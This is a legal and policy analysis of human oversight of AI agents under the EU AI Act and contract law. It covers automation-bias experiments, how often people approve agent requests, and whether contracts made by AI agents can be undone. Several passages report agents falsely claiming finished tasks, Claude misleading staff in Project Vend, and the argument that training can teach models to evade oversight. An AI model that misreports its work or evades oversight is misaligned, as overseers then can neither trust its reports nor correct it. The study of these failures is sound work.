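| Limits set in advance, with sampling afterwards | The range of permitted orders, and future orders after each inspection | Rarely, because the agent has usually sent the order already | Changing the limits is a form of intervention, but a halt needs a stop control | Yes for recurring problems, no for a particular order |
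| A stop power alone | All future orders at once | No, except by ceasing to use the system | Yes, if the system halts safely | Only if something alerts the overseer to the problem |

All four arrangements also depend on the overseer's authority and competence, and overseers may need to update their knowledge often. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks to different underlying models, so a person who has learned how an agent handles one task cannot assume that it handles another equally well.

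A stop button alone is probably not enough for a high-risk agent, because the overseer cannot override a single output without shutting everything down. Approving each act gives the most control in theory, but at this volume it would probably become a formality. A better solution is to combine methods. The company in the example could hold the 40 orders above its threshold for approval and check a random sample of 40 others, which one person could do in four hours. Together with firm limits and a stop button, this would prevent the most serious mistakes and reveal many of the recurring ones. Small but dangerous orders would still get through unless the company also held orders based on their contents.

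The tutoring platform's choice of arrangement also matters under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a person properly approves each termination, the decision falls outside the ban. Setting general limits is unlikely to be enough, because the person who sets them has not considered the individual tutor's case.

### Is setting limits in advance oversight "in use"?

Article 14(1) requires that people can effectively oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use". It is debatable whether someone who mainly sets limits beforehand is doing that.

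On a narrow reading, oversight must take place while the system operates. Nannini and colleagues write that Article 14 requires effective oversight during use and that providing for it in the design is not enough. Someone who configures an agent with a spending limit in January and then leaves it alone is not overseeing it. The wording of paragraph 4 supports this reading, since overseers can only monitor, intervene in or interrupt a system that is running.

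Baum and colleagues offer a wider reading. They agree that oversight applies while a system is in use, but they count setting its limits as part of use, which they divide into three phases: a person specifies the task and its limits, the agent acts, and the person inspects the result. They also link their approach to the abilities in paragraph 4. Inspectable records help the overseer monitor the system, limits expressed as reasons help them interpret its output, and revisable limits help them override it and intervene. The operational limits in Recital 73 give this reading some support, although the recital does not treat them as a substitute for a system that responds to its operator.

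The two readings differ in fewer cases than one might expect. The "period" in Article 14(1) naturally runs from the first day of use to the last, including the hours when the agent is idle. An overseer who examines February's orders and lowers the spending limit in March is exercising oversight during use on either reading. The readings differ over a limit that a deployer sets once and never revisits. The narrow reading is more convincing there, because nobody is monitoring anything. Baum and colleagues would probably not accept this either, since they require inspection and revision and want limits to complement direct intervention.

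Deployers might worry that writing detailed limits for a system counts as a substantial modification and so gives them the duties of a provider. Baum and colleagues treat this as an open question. Such limits seem unlikely to count as a substantial modification if the provider built the system to accept them and covered them in its conformity assessment.

### Relying on the agent's own account

An overseer who approves an order or inspects a week's purchases often relies on a summary that the agent wrote. Baum and colleagues and Nannini and colleagues both cite *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers deliberately tried to make deployed agents fail. Some agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. In Project Vend, as Gardhouse and colleagues tell it, Claude misled company staff and at one point proposed to deliver products in person. An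 overseer would immediately recognise that as impossible, but a false report that the agent has cancelled an order for 5,000 bearings is harder to detect and might go unnoticed until the goods arrive.

Nannini and colleagues argue that training can also teach a model to evade oversight, if evasion helped it to earn rewards, and that instructions cannot rule this out. They therefore want the constraints on an agent to be outside the model. For the same reason, the records that an overseer uses should come from outside the model. The policy engine that Kaptein and colleagues describe would produce a separate log of each proposed action, the rules applied and the decision, although the log would contain sensitive data and need protection. The log would also have to be readable because, as Baum and colleagues point out, a million machine-readable justifications do not help a person who cannot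 read them.

Ordinary business records already provide some independent evidence. The company's overseer could compare a few of the agent's reports each day with the suppliers' confirmations and the bank's payment records. If the reports are wrong, the overseer also has to re-examine the orders they approved based on those reports.

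## Do human overseers catch the errors they are meant to catch?

Overseers often miss errors, even when they have the authority, information and time to correct a system. Researchers documented automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, in aviation and medicine long before the AI Act. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and trust a system less than a person even when the system has been shown to be more accurate. Depending on the bias, a credit officer may let a bad refusal stand or overturn a good one.

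### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The most relevant experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2024) tests whether professionals prevent discrimination when they are free to ignore an AI system's recommendations.

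The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants did sums for five minutes, which stood in for a job. They also played a game in which they received a loan worth about €4.30, saw it triple, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained two kinds of AI system on the results. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system ignored both.

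Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a fair system and 477 saw recommendations from a generic one. The researchers told those who saw recommendations which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic kind that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

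The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

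Professionals who decided alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias based on nationality.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is harder to assess because the experiment compared people who had AI recommendations with people who had none, and did not compare either group with a system deciding alone. The professionals followed the generic system so loosely that their choices may well have been less discriminatory than the system's.

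The exact figures probably don't carry over to real lending. The stakes were a few euros, nobody could complain, and a credit officer usually judges one application against a standard instead of choosing between two people. But the participants did similar work for a living, and they had a warning and an explanation of the grades. If that did not make them more sceptical of the biased system, a lender should not assume it will be enough for its credit officers.

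In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they represented their employer's perspective, and they were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A lender can give little feedback on refusals because it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### When does a review make decisions more accurate?

A review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more decisions than they get wrong. Suppose a lender's system decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A credit officer checks them all and reverses half of the wrong decisions and 4 per cent of the 950 correct ones. The officer has corrected 25 decisions and introduced 38 new errors, so the lender now has 63 wrong decisions instead of 50.

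If the system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the officer has to be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one (950 ÷ 50) to reduce the total number of errors. If the officer sees only borderline applications, and the system gets one in five of those wrong, the ratio has to exceed only four. Oversight is therefore more promising when the lender selects the cases the system is likely to get wrong. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrongly refused loan may matter far more to the applicant than a bad loan does to the bank.

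Earlier research had already raised doubts. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites 2024 work by Sele and Chugunova, which suggests that people are more willing to use AI when a human is involved, but that the human may make the results less accurate. In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) described an online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations. Walter recommended relying on human monitors only where they had been proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

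Ben Green reached a similar conclusion in 2022 after reviewing policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* summarises the review as finding that such policies generally fail to fix the flaws of controversial algorithms, make the algorithms seem legitimate, and shield vendors and agencies from accountability. Green wanted agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to approve the justification. A private lender has no comparable public to approve its justification, but it could still be required to produce the evidence.

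Medical experiments measure automation bias more directly because a diagnosis can usually be checked. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not show that the clinicians made more errors with the system than without it. It also cannot be used to estimate how often a lender's officers will make mistakes, because they judge predictions about repayment rather than visible injuries.

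### How often do people approve an agent's requests?

The newest evidence comes from programmers who use AI agents to write software. The agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, which is a form of prior approval. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

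Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professionals. Partway through a session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 participants, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Participants rejected about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. The human participants stopped only six that the check had missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most requests with this check, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The participants worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects.

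Other studies are consistent with a loss of attention, though less conclusive:

- *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, with a median of 17 reviews each. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Better code could explain part of this.
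- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved all actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

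The overseer of a purchasing agent also reviews many similar requests, nearly all of them harmless, so their attention probably also falls over a long session. The 13.6 per cent figure probably does not apply, because an order for 5,000 bearings is easier to understand than a line of code, and a full-time overseer is not trying to finish another task. None of these studies tested decisions such as ending a tutor's contract, where the effect on a person might make the reviewer more careful.

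A long run of approvals is also weak evidence that an agent should have more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. If an overseer has approved the last 500 orders, the manufacturer should check how carefully the overseer reviewed them before raising the agent's spending limit.

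People seem to pay more attention to whole plans than to individual requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposes and 3 per cent of individual requests, though many of the plan rejections may concern taste, not safety. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. That finding gives some support to Baum and Laux's argument that well-run supervision may protect people better than formal approval of every decision.

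### Do explanations, training and other remedies work?

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests questions that a company could ask about its measures against automation bias. They cover explanations, "learning to defer" (a system passes certain cases to a person), "frictional AI" (a system deliberately makes it harder to accept an output without thinking), and whether more than one person oversees each case.

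In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, neither explanations nor a warning about the exact problem they faced made the professionals treat the biased system differently. Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than other developers. This is only a correlation, and people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

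Gaudeul and colleagues recommend, but did not test, training and clear guidance on when to override a system. Training could plausibly help an officer who cannot interpret a credit score, though it is less likely to help one who has already read 300 files that day. Reviewing fewer requests should help with fatigue, but participants in Anthropic's test missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

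According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient understanding of the situation, enough self-control to act on their own judgement, and suitable intentions. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment could choose any applicant and knew how the system worked. But their pay depended on performance, not fairness, and those interviewed sided with their employer. A lender that rewards credit officers for speed and low default rates gives them similar incentives, which a clearer screen would not change.

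In a case study of lending, the Berlin research institute HIIG reached a more favourable view of human judgement, which it considers indispensable in ambiguous cases. A case study cannot measure how many errors people prevent, but this conclusion is consistent with the calculation above, because an officer is most likely to correct more errors than they introduce when an application is ambiguous.

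### What does a duty to enable awareness achieve?

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the drafting history to explain why legislators named only this one. One possible reason is that legislators thought it worse for overseers to wrongly accept a system's output than to wrongly reject it. But wrongful rejections also cause harm, such as when a credit officer wrongly overrides an approval and denies someone a loan they should have received.

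Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet its duty on automation bias just by printing a warning in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so the measures must actually reduce the bias. The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 supports them. However, paragraph 4 mentions only awareness, and a provider could argue that it is not responsible for what overseers do with that awareness.

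The provider also controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the system and the screen and writes the instructions. The deployer controls how many cases an overseer handles, how tired they become and whether anyone holds them accountable for the result. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading Article 14 together with Article 26(2), which requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training and support. A lender that deploys the system would then have to address the causes within its control. This reading is convincing, since a lender that overloads its officers is hardly supporting them.

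Enforcing either duty is difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision does not prove bias, because the officer might have made the same mistake without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it too expensive to recreate the situation as an experiment. They expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the information given to overseers and the time stamps on their decisions. A lender would struggle to show that oversight was effective if its officer had spent two seconds confirming each of 300 refusals.

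Sometimes there is no agreed right answer against which to check an overseer's decision. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, a provider considers a recruitment system fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75 per cent of the men's. An overseer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's threshold. Accepting the result therefore does not show automation bias.

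Laux and Ruschemeier may be too pessimistic about testing. A company that plants the errors itself, as in the forced-error tests that Spain's AI agency recommends, knows the right answers in advance. Anthropic's study shows that such a test can be run with more than a thousand people. To separate automation bias from ordinary carelessness, a lender would also need some officers to judge the same files without seeing the system's recommendation. That takes more effort, but a lender could do it with a few dozen files before any dispute arises. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that without such tests a regulator can observe only procedure.

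Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that companies would have to update their measures as the evidence changes. The research covered would include biases other than automation bias, such as algorithm aversion, which the Act does not address. But the draft standard on human oversight is mainly for providers, so citing this research there would do little about workload and incentives at the deployer.

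### Who takes the blame for missed errors?

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, worries about what happens to overseers who had no realistic chance of preventing a failure. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises her argument, which focuses on public authorities. Civil servants may be formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the understanding or time to influence them. Fink calls this "setting the human up for failure". Nannini and colleagues report that she also says the overseer could become a "liability sponge".

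In a 2019 paper, Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a faulty system, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Fink adds that an organisation may relax its other safeguards because it has put a human in place. For example, a lender might test its scoring system less thoroughly because a credit officer can override it. If the officer misses most errors, applicants would have been better off with more thorough testing and no officer.

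The concern applies to private companies too. Although a credit officer has no duties under Article 14 or 26, the lender can discipline the officer or blame the officer's mistake when a customer complains. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) advises organisations to give reviewers enough time and fair working conditions, and not to use oversight to shift responsibility for system failures onto them. Logs could also help by recording how many files the officer had to review and how quickly.

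### What can people do better?

According to Fink, people are poor at double-checking the accuracy of a system's output, but they can listen to the person affected. A loan applicant might explain that an unpaid phone bill belonged to a previous tenant, which gives the credit officer a fact that the system lacked. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues also saw judging an applicant's specific situation as their strength. They never spoke to the applicants in the experiment, so it could not measure the benefit of listening to them.

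A review on request may also improve accuracy because people often know when a system has used false information about them. If the system is wrong more often in the refusals people contest than in refusals overall, the officer needs less skill to do more good than harm.

Oversight can be valuable even when the original decision was correct. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) connects it with accountability, empathy and non-discrimination. A tutor who loses their income may reasonably expect to speak to someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. That person still needs the authority to change the outcome, or they can offer only sympathy. The tutor also has to know that a system made the decision, and the EDPS warns that people do not always know this.

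## Can an overseer undo a contract that an AI system has made?

Even an overseer who notices an error may be too late to change its legal effect. Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the overseer to "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output. But if the output was an acceptance that has reached the other party, there is already a contract. The other party is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system, so Article 14 does not oblige it to give up the contract.

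What the overseer can still undo depends on contract law, and above all on timing. (Whether a breach of Article 14 could itself make the contract invalid is a separate question.)

### Whose declaration is it?

If an AI purchasing agent sends an order that nobody at the company wanted, the company may first argue that the order was not its own. Whether that argument succeeds depends on the rules on attribution. EU law has no specific rule for automated contracts, and MediaLaws' *Automated Contracting in Europe* reports that in early 2025 the Commission was still considering whether to propose one. The E-Commerce Directive obliges Member States to allow contracts by electronic means, but as Hacker and Holweg (2026) point out in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, it has no general rule on attribution for systems that replace a person at the moment of contracting. The matter is therefore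 left to national law, which can hold users to the declarations their systems make.

International texts take the same approach, but their legal force varies. Under Article 12 of the 2005 UN Convention on electronic contracting, a lack of human review alone does not invalidate a contract. The Convention is a treaty, so it binds only the states that have ratified it, and Germany has not. It also excludes purchases for personal or household use. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell points out in *Human Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2025) that the Convention's explanatory note is based on the assumption that programming determines what a system can do, though the note acknowledges that systems which learn may go beyond their programming.

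The 2024 Model Law applies only where a state has enacted it. Under Article 7, an action carried out by an automated system is attributed by any procedure the parties have agreed on or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. According to UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a court should identify this person objectively, for example by asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An order is therefore still the manufacturer's even if it rents its purchasing agent from a software company. The manufacturer may have a claim against the software company, but that does not affect the supplier.

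Article 8 of the Model Law is an optional rule on unexpected actions. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected the act and the other party knew this or should have known it. Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders 5,000 bearings instead of the usual 500. A supplier that has delivered 500 a month for years might well have to ask whether the order is right, but a new supplier would have no reason to.

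The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for European law, has written rules for consumers who use "digital assistants" to make contracts. Its members adopted them on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules are non-binding suggestions to legislators. The institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises two rules relevant to human control. Under Article 6 of the rules, the supplier of an assistant must let consumers confirm or object to what it does, or opt out entirely. Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer if it deviates from reasonable expectations.

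That summary of Article 22 does not mention what the trader knew, which is essential under the Model Law. At the same event, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that the rules could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. A shop that receives an ordinary order for shoes cannot tell that the consumer's assistant has malfunctioned. Dirk Staudenmayer, a Commission official, welcomed the rules in general but thought some went too far and could hold back innovation.

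### Can the company withdraw its offer?

If the agent's order is an offer, the company can withdraw it with a message that reaches the supplier before the order or at the same time. A phone call could do this if the order was sent by post, but a withdrawal can almost never arrive in time if the order was emailed. In 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (VII ZR 895/21) held that an email between businesses arrives once it is available on the recipient's mail server during business hours, even if nobody has opened it. The company in that case had tried to withdraw a settlement offer 37 minutes after emailing it, and the court held that this was too late.

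Once the offer has arrived, the answer depends on the applicable law:

- German law holds the sender to an offer for as long as a reply can be expected, unless the offer excludes this.
- English law generally lets the sender revoke an offer until the other side accepts, even after a promise to keep it open, unless the other side gave something in return for that promise.
- The UN Sales Convention covers many cross-border sales between businesses. The buyer can revoke until the supplier dispatches its acceptance, unless the order was irrevocable, for instance because it set a fixed deadline for acceptance.

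A German manufacturer could therefore revoke the same order if the supplier were in Austria, but not if the supplier were in Germany. If the supplier had already made a binding offer, there is no time to revoke the order, because the agent's order is then the acceptance.

### When does a mistake release the company?

Many legal systems let a party escape a contract made by mistake, but the conditions differ between Member States. Hacker and Holweg regard this as one of two main gaps in the law on AI agents.

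In 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let an online shop rescind a contract for a laptop and recover it, although the shop's system had automatically confirmed the customer's order (VIII ZR 79/04). An employee had entered the correct price of €2,650, but faulty software changed it to €245 during the transfer to the website. The court held that there was a contract, but it treated the software's error like a typing error because the price shown to the customer was not the price the shop had chosen. German law requires anyone who rescinds a contract because of such a mistake to act without undue delay and to compensate the other party for losses suffered by relying on the contract.

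The same court ruled in 2012 on a flight booking (X ZR 37/12). A customer booked two seats online and entered "still unknown" as the second passenger's name, although the website warned that names could not be changed later. The airline's system confirmed the booking and charged both fares. The court found no contract for the second seat. A declaration has the meaning a human recipient would reasonably give it, however the computer processes it, and a human would have seen that the customer had not named a passenger. On this reasoning, an obviously absurd order from an AI agent would also have the meaning a human reader would reasonably give it.

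In the laptop case, an employee had chosen a price and the software changed it. An AI agent may choose the price or quantity itself. A manufacturer's agent might, for example, order 5,000 bearings when it should have ordered 500. If the agent calculated 500 and a faulty interface added a zero, the manufacturer should be able to rely on the 2005 ruling. If the agent misjudged demand, the order matches its calculation, and nobody at the company had a different number in mind. Under German law, the sender generally bears the risk of errors in the reasoning behind a declaration, so the manufacturer would probably remain bound. An overseer is likely to meet this kind of error often, since companies buy agents to make such judgements.

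### Quoine v B2C2

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered mistakes by trading programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency platform on which B2C2 traded automatically. As Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell recounts, on 19 April 2017 B2C2's program sold Ethereum to two other users in up to thirteen trades. The price was 10 Bitcoin per unit, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 Bitcoin. This happened because Quoine had failed to update parts of its own system and so lost its outside price data. Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them.

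Quoine had the technical power that Article 14 would give an overseer, and used it to reverse obviously anomalous trades. But the platform's terms made completed orders irreversible, and the court held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Quoine relied on a later document that allowed it to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the court held that this document was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users proper notice of it.

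Quoine also argued that the buyers' mistake made the trades void. In Singapore, this defence requires that the other party knew of the mistake. Because a program cannot know anything, the majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known, from the time of programming until the trades. The programmer had set 10 Bitcoin as a fallback price for when market data ran short, and the court did not find that this was meant to exploit other traders' mistakes. The majority also thought the buyers had been wrong about how the platform would work, not about the terms of the trades. One judge dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental mistake.

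The majority's test suits B2C2's program, which always produced the same output from the same input. It fits an AI agent less well, because the people who built or configured the agent may not have known it would deal in bearings, let alone at what price. The dissenting judge's question is easier to apply, since a court can ask what a salesperson at the supplier would have thought of the order. The judgment does not bind courts in the EU.

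### What if the agent exceeded its authority?

An employee who signs a contract without authority ordinarily does not bind the company. The rules on authority were written for people, but some lawyers apply them to AI agents. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says "I Agree," Who's Consenting?* describes agency as the orthodox approach in European law, whereas UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools. Under either approach, the AI's contracts normally bind the company. But if the AI breaks its instructions, the company can argue that the AI exceeded its authority only if the law treats the AI as an agent.

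For example, the manufacturer might limit its agent to €10,000 per order, and the agent might place an order for €20,000. Hacker and Holweg would hold the manufacturer to the order unless the supplier knew or should have known of the limit. They compare this with German company law, under which internal limits on a managing director's powers do not affect outsiders. They would also like legislators to list transactions that AI agents may not conclude at all, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. The list could include sales of core assets and commitments above a set value, such as €1 million.

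For other transactions, they propose an "authority traffic light". A company would choose a standard grade of authority for its agent, which people would see as a colour and other machines would read as verifiable data. Their example is Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. If a label had shown that the chatbot could sell tickets but not grant discounts, its promise of a discount would have been void.

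A similar label could tell suppliers that an employee must confirm any order above €10,000. The overseer's veto would then have an effect outside the company. Suppliers might object that the manufacturer could confirm a large order if prices rise and reject it if they fall, so the label would need a deadline for the decision. Current EU law does not require such labels, and a supplier can ignore a limit it has no reason to know about.

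### Can a consumer simply withdraw?

Consumers can undo a contract much more easily, because the Consumer Rights Directive lets them withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Someone whose shopping agent buys the wrong shoes can send them back, although the right has exceptions, such as custom-made goods. Only the consumer has this right, so a shop whose pricing agent sells shoes for €1 cannot use it, and neither can the manufacturer.

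A consumer whose agent placed an order may not be bound by it, because the Directive requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that they are undertaking to pay, typically by clicking a button. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) considers it unclear whether an agent can do this for the consumer or whether the consumer has to confirm separately. Agents that order through a direct data connection bypass the button. They also bypass the online withdrawal function that traders must now provide, so Busch raises the possibility of an equivalent that machines can use. Busch, who helped draft the Institute's 2025 rules, adds that EU consumer law offers little guidance on who bears the cost of a purchase the consumer did not expect.

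### An order at three in the morning

The timeline below applies these rules to the manufacturer, which is in Germany. Its agent orders 5,000 bearings at €4 each, although the factory needs only 500. In this example, the order sets no deadline and no special terms apply.

| Time | What has happened | What the overseer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| 2:40 | The agent has drafted the order but not sent it | Everything. The overseer can change or delete the draft |
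| 2:50 | The order has reached the supplier, which has not yet accepted | The whole order, if the supplier is in Austria and the UN Sales Convention applies. If the supplier is in Germany, nothing without its consent |
| 3:00 | The supplier's acceptance has reached the manufacturer | Nothing without the supplier's consent, unless the law on mistake or authority helps |
| 8:00 | The overseer arrives and presses the stop button | Drafts and future orders. The contract made at 3:00 still stands |

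With two automated systems, the ten minutes between order and acceptance could be less than a second. If a salesperson at the supplier instead accepts orders at nine, an overseer who arrives at eight has an hour to revoke the order to Austria. The automatic message at 3:00 may also only acknowledge that the order has arrived, in which case there is no contract yet.

After 3:00, the overseer can still block the payment and have the warehouse turn the lorry away, but doing so would breach the contract. If the supplier then ended the contract and resold the bearings at €3.50, it could claim the €2,500 difference in price, plus any further loss. Paying this may be cheaper for the manufacturer than spending €18,000 on 4,500 bearings it does not need. The manufacturer would usually do better to phone the supplier, which might take back the surplus for a fee.

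### What does "reverse the output" mean?

The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, but lenders, employers and platforms that use high-risk systems face the same timing problem. The rest of the Act does not support reading "reverse" in Article 14(4)(d) so widely that the overseer may cancel a contract against the other party's will. It has no rules on returning goods or money, or on compensating someone who relied on the contract. Legislators are unlikely to have taken away a contractual right without mentioning it.

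On a narrower reading, the overseer must be able to correct the decision internally. The lender's credit officer could change a refusal to an approval, and the platform's overseer could unblock the tutor's account. Contract law would decide what happens to any declaration already sent. This reading fits the wording, because the Article refers to reversing the system's "output" and does not mention its legal consequences.

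Under this reading, a system could send binding declarations immediately and still comply, as long as somebody could correct the company's records afterwards. That would hardly be effective oversight. A stronger reading would therefore require the provider to design the system so that the overseer can intervene before a declaration becomes binding.

If the system holds each declaration for two hours and then sends it, whether or not anyone has looked at it, that is still only supervision, so the objection that the delay brings in prior approval fails. A better objection is that many declarations threaten nobody's rights, so delaying all of them would serve no purpose.

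The stronger reading is convincing where the binding declaration itself creates a serious risk that the deployer cannot repair afterwards. Nannini and colleagues reach a similar result for irreversible actions in general. Elsewhere, an internal correction is enough. The two readings lead to different results in fewer high-risk cases than one might expect, because the person on the other side often wants the correction too:

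- **A wrongly refused loan.** There is no contract to undo. The credit officer can offer the loan the next day, and the applicant will probably accept. An internal correction is usually enough, unless the applicant needed the money that night.
- **A wrongly dismissed tutor.** The platform may need the tutor's consent to withdraw a notice that has arrived, but the tutor has every reason to agree. Because of the missed lessons, the system should still hold the notice until the overseer has had a chance to read it.
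- **A wrongly approved loan.** Once the applicant has accepted, the lender cannot reverse the approval alone. Article 14 does not help if the lender is only worried about its own money. If the loan would ruin the borrower, there is a better case for a pause before the system sends the agreement.
- **Discriminatory hiring.** An employer's system sends ten job offers, and all ten candidates accept. The overseer then discovers that the system had marked down women. Reversing the offers would take jobs from people who have contracts and did nothing wrong, while an internal correction would come too late for the women it rejected. Here, effective oversight requires a pause before the offers go out.

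### How can a contract give the overseer more time?

Businesses can also agree in advance on what happens when an automated system places a bad order. The European Law Institute is drafting standard terms for this with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is the seventh working draft, dated 28 May 2026, and the Institute's governing bodies have not approved it. The project will also cover consumer contracts and runs until March 2027 (European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*). Even the final terms will bind only businesses that include them in their contracts.

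Under the draft, each party bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties can then choose among four exceptions for unexpected outcomes, which they may define as actions outside the limits in their contract. Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier have agreed that no automated order may exceed 1,000 bearings. The order for 5,000 is then unexpected, with these results:

| Option | Does the order bind the manufacturer? | What must the overseer do? |
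|---|---|---|
| A | No | Nothing, under the wording of the term |
| B | Yes, unless both parties decide otherwise | Notify the supplier promptly and persuade it |
| C | No, although the manufacturer may choose to accept the order | Tell the supplier promptly either way |
| D | Only if the manufacturer does not object promptly | Object promptly |

Option D suits an overseer best. It lets someone who finds the order at eight in the morning cancel its effects, and it protects the supplier from an objection weeks later. Option A leaves the supplier unsure whether it can rely on an order. Option B gives the overseer little more than a right to ask, and Option C does not specify what happens if the notice is late. The draft does not define "prompt" in hours, so the parties should. None of the options covers a bad decision that is within the agreed limit, such as an order for 900 unnecessary bearings.

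The draft contains no general right to approve or cancel an order. One of its terms even stops the parties from contesting a contract solely because no authorised person supervised the system. They can still add a requirement of human review, because that term lets them use automated systems only under the conditions in their contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell accepts that parties may make an automated declaration depend on human review before it takes effect, and the Model Law leaves such agreements alone. Three kinds of clause would give the overseer time:

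- **Confirmation clause.** An order from the buyer's system has no effect until a named employee confirms it.
- **Conditional acceptance.** The supplier's system accepts at 3:00, but the contract takes effect only if the buyer has not objected by noon.
- **Cancellation window.** The contract takes effect at 3:00, and the buyer may cancel it until noon unless the supplier has already sent the goods.

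If the overseer is ill, the factory gets no bearings under a confirmation clause but gets 5,000 under the other two. In Baum and Laux's terms, the confirmation clause works like a gate and the others like a switch. A confirmation clause also requires as much work as prior approval, so companies would probably limit it to large or unusual orders.

Suppliers have reason to resist a free right to cancel. If the market price of bearings falls by 10 per cent during the morning, the buyer could cancel its €20,000 order, buy elsewhere and save €2,000. The supplier might therefore charge for the right or allow cancellation only when the order exceeds an agreed quantity.

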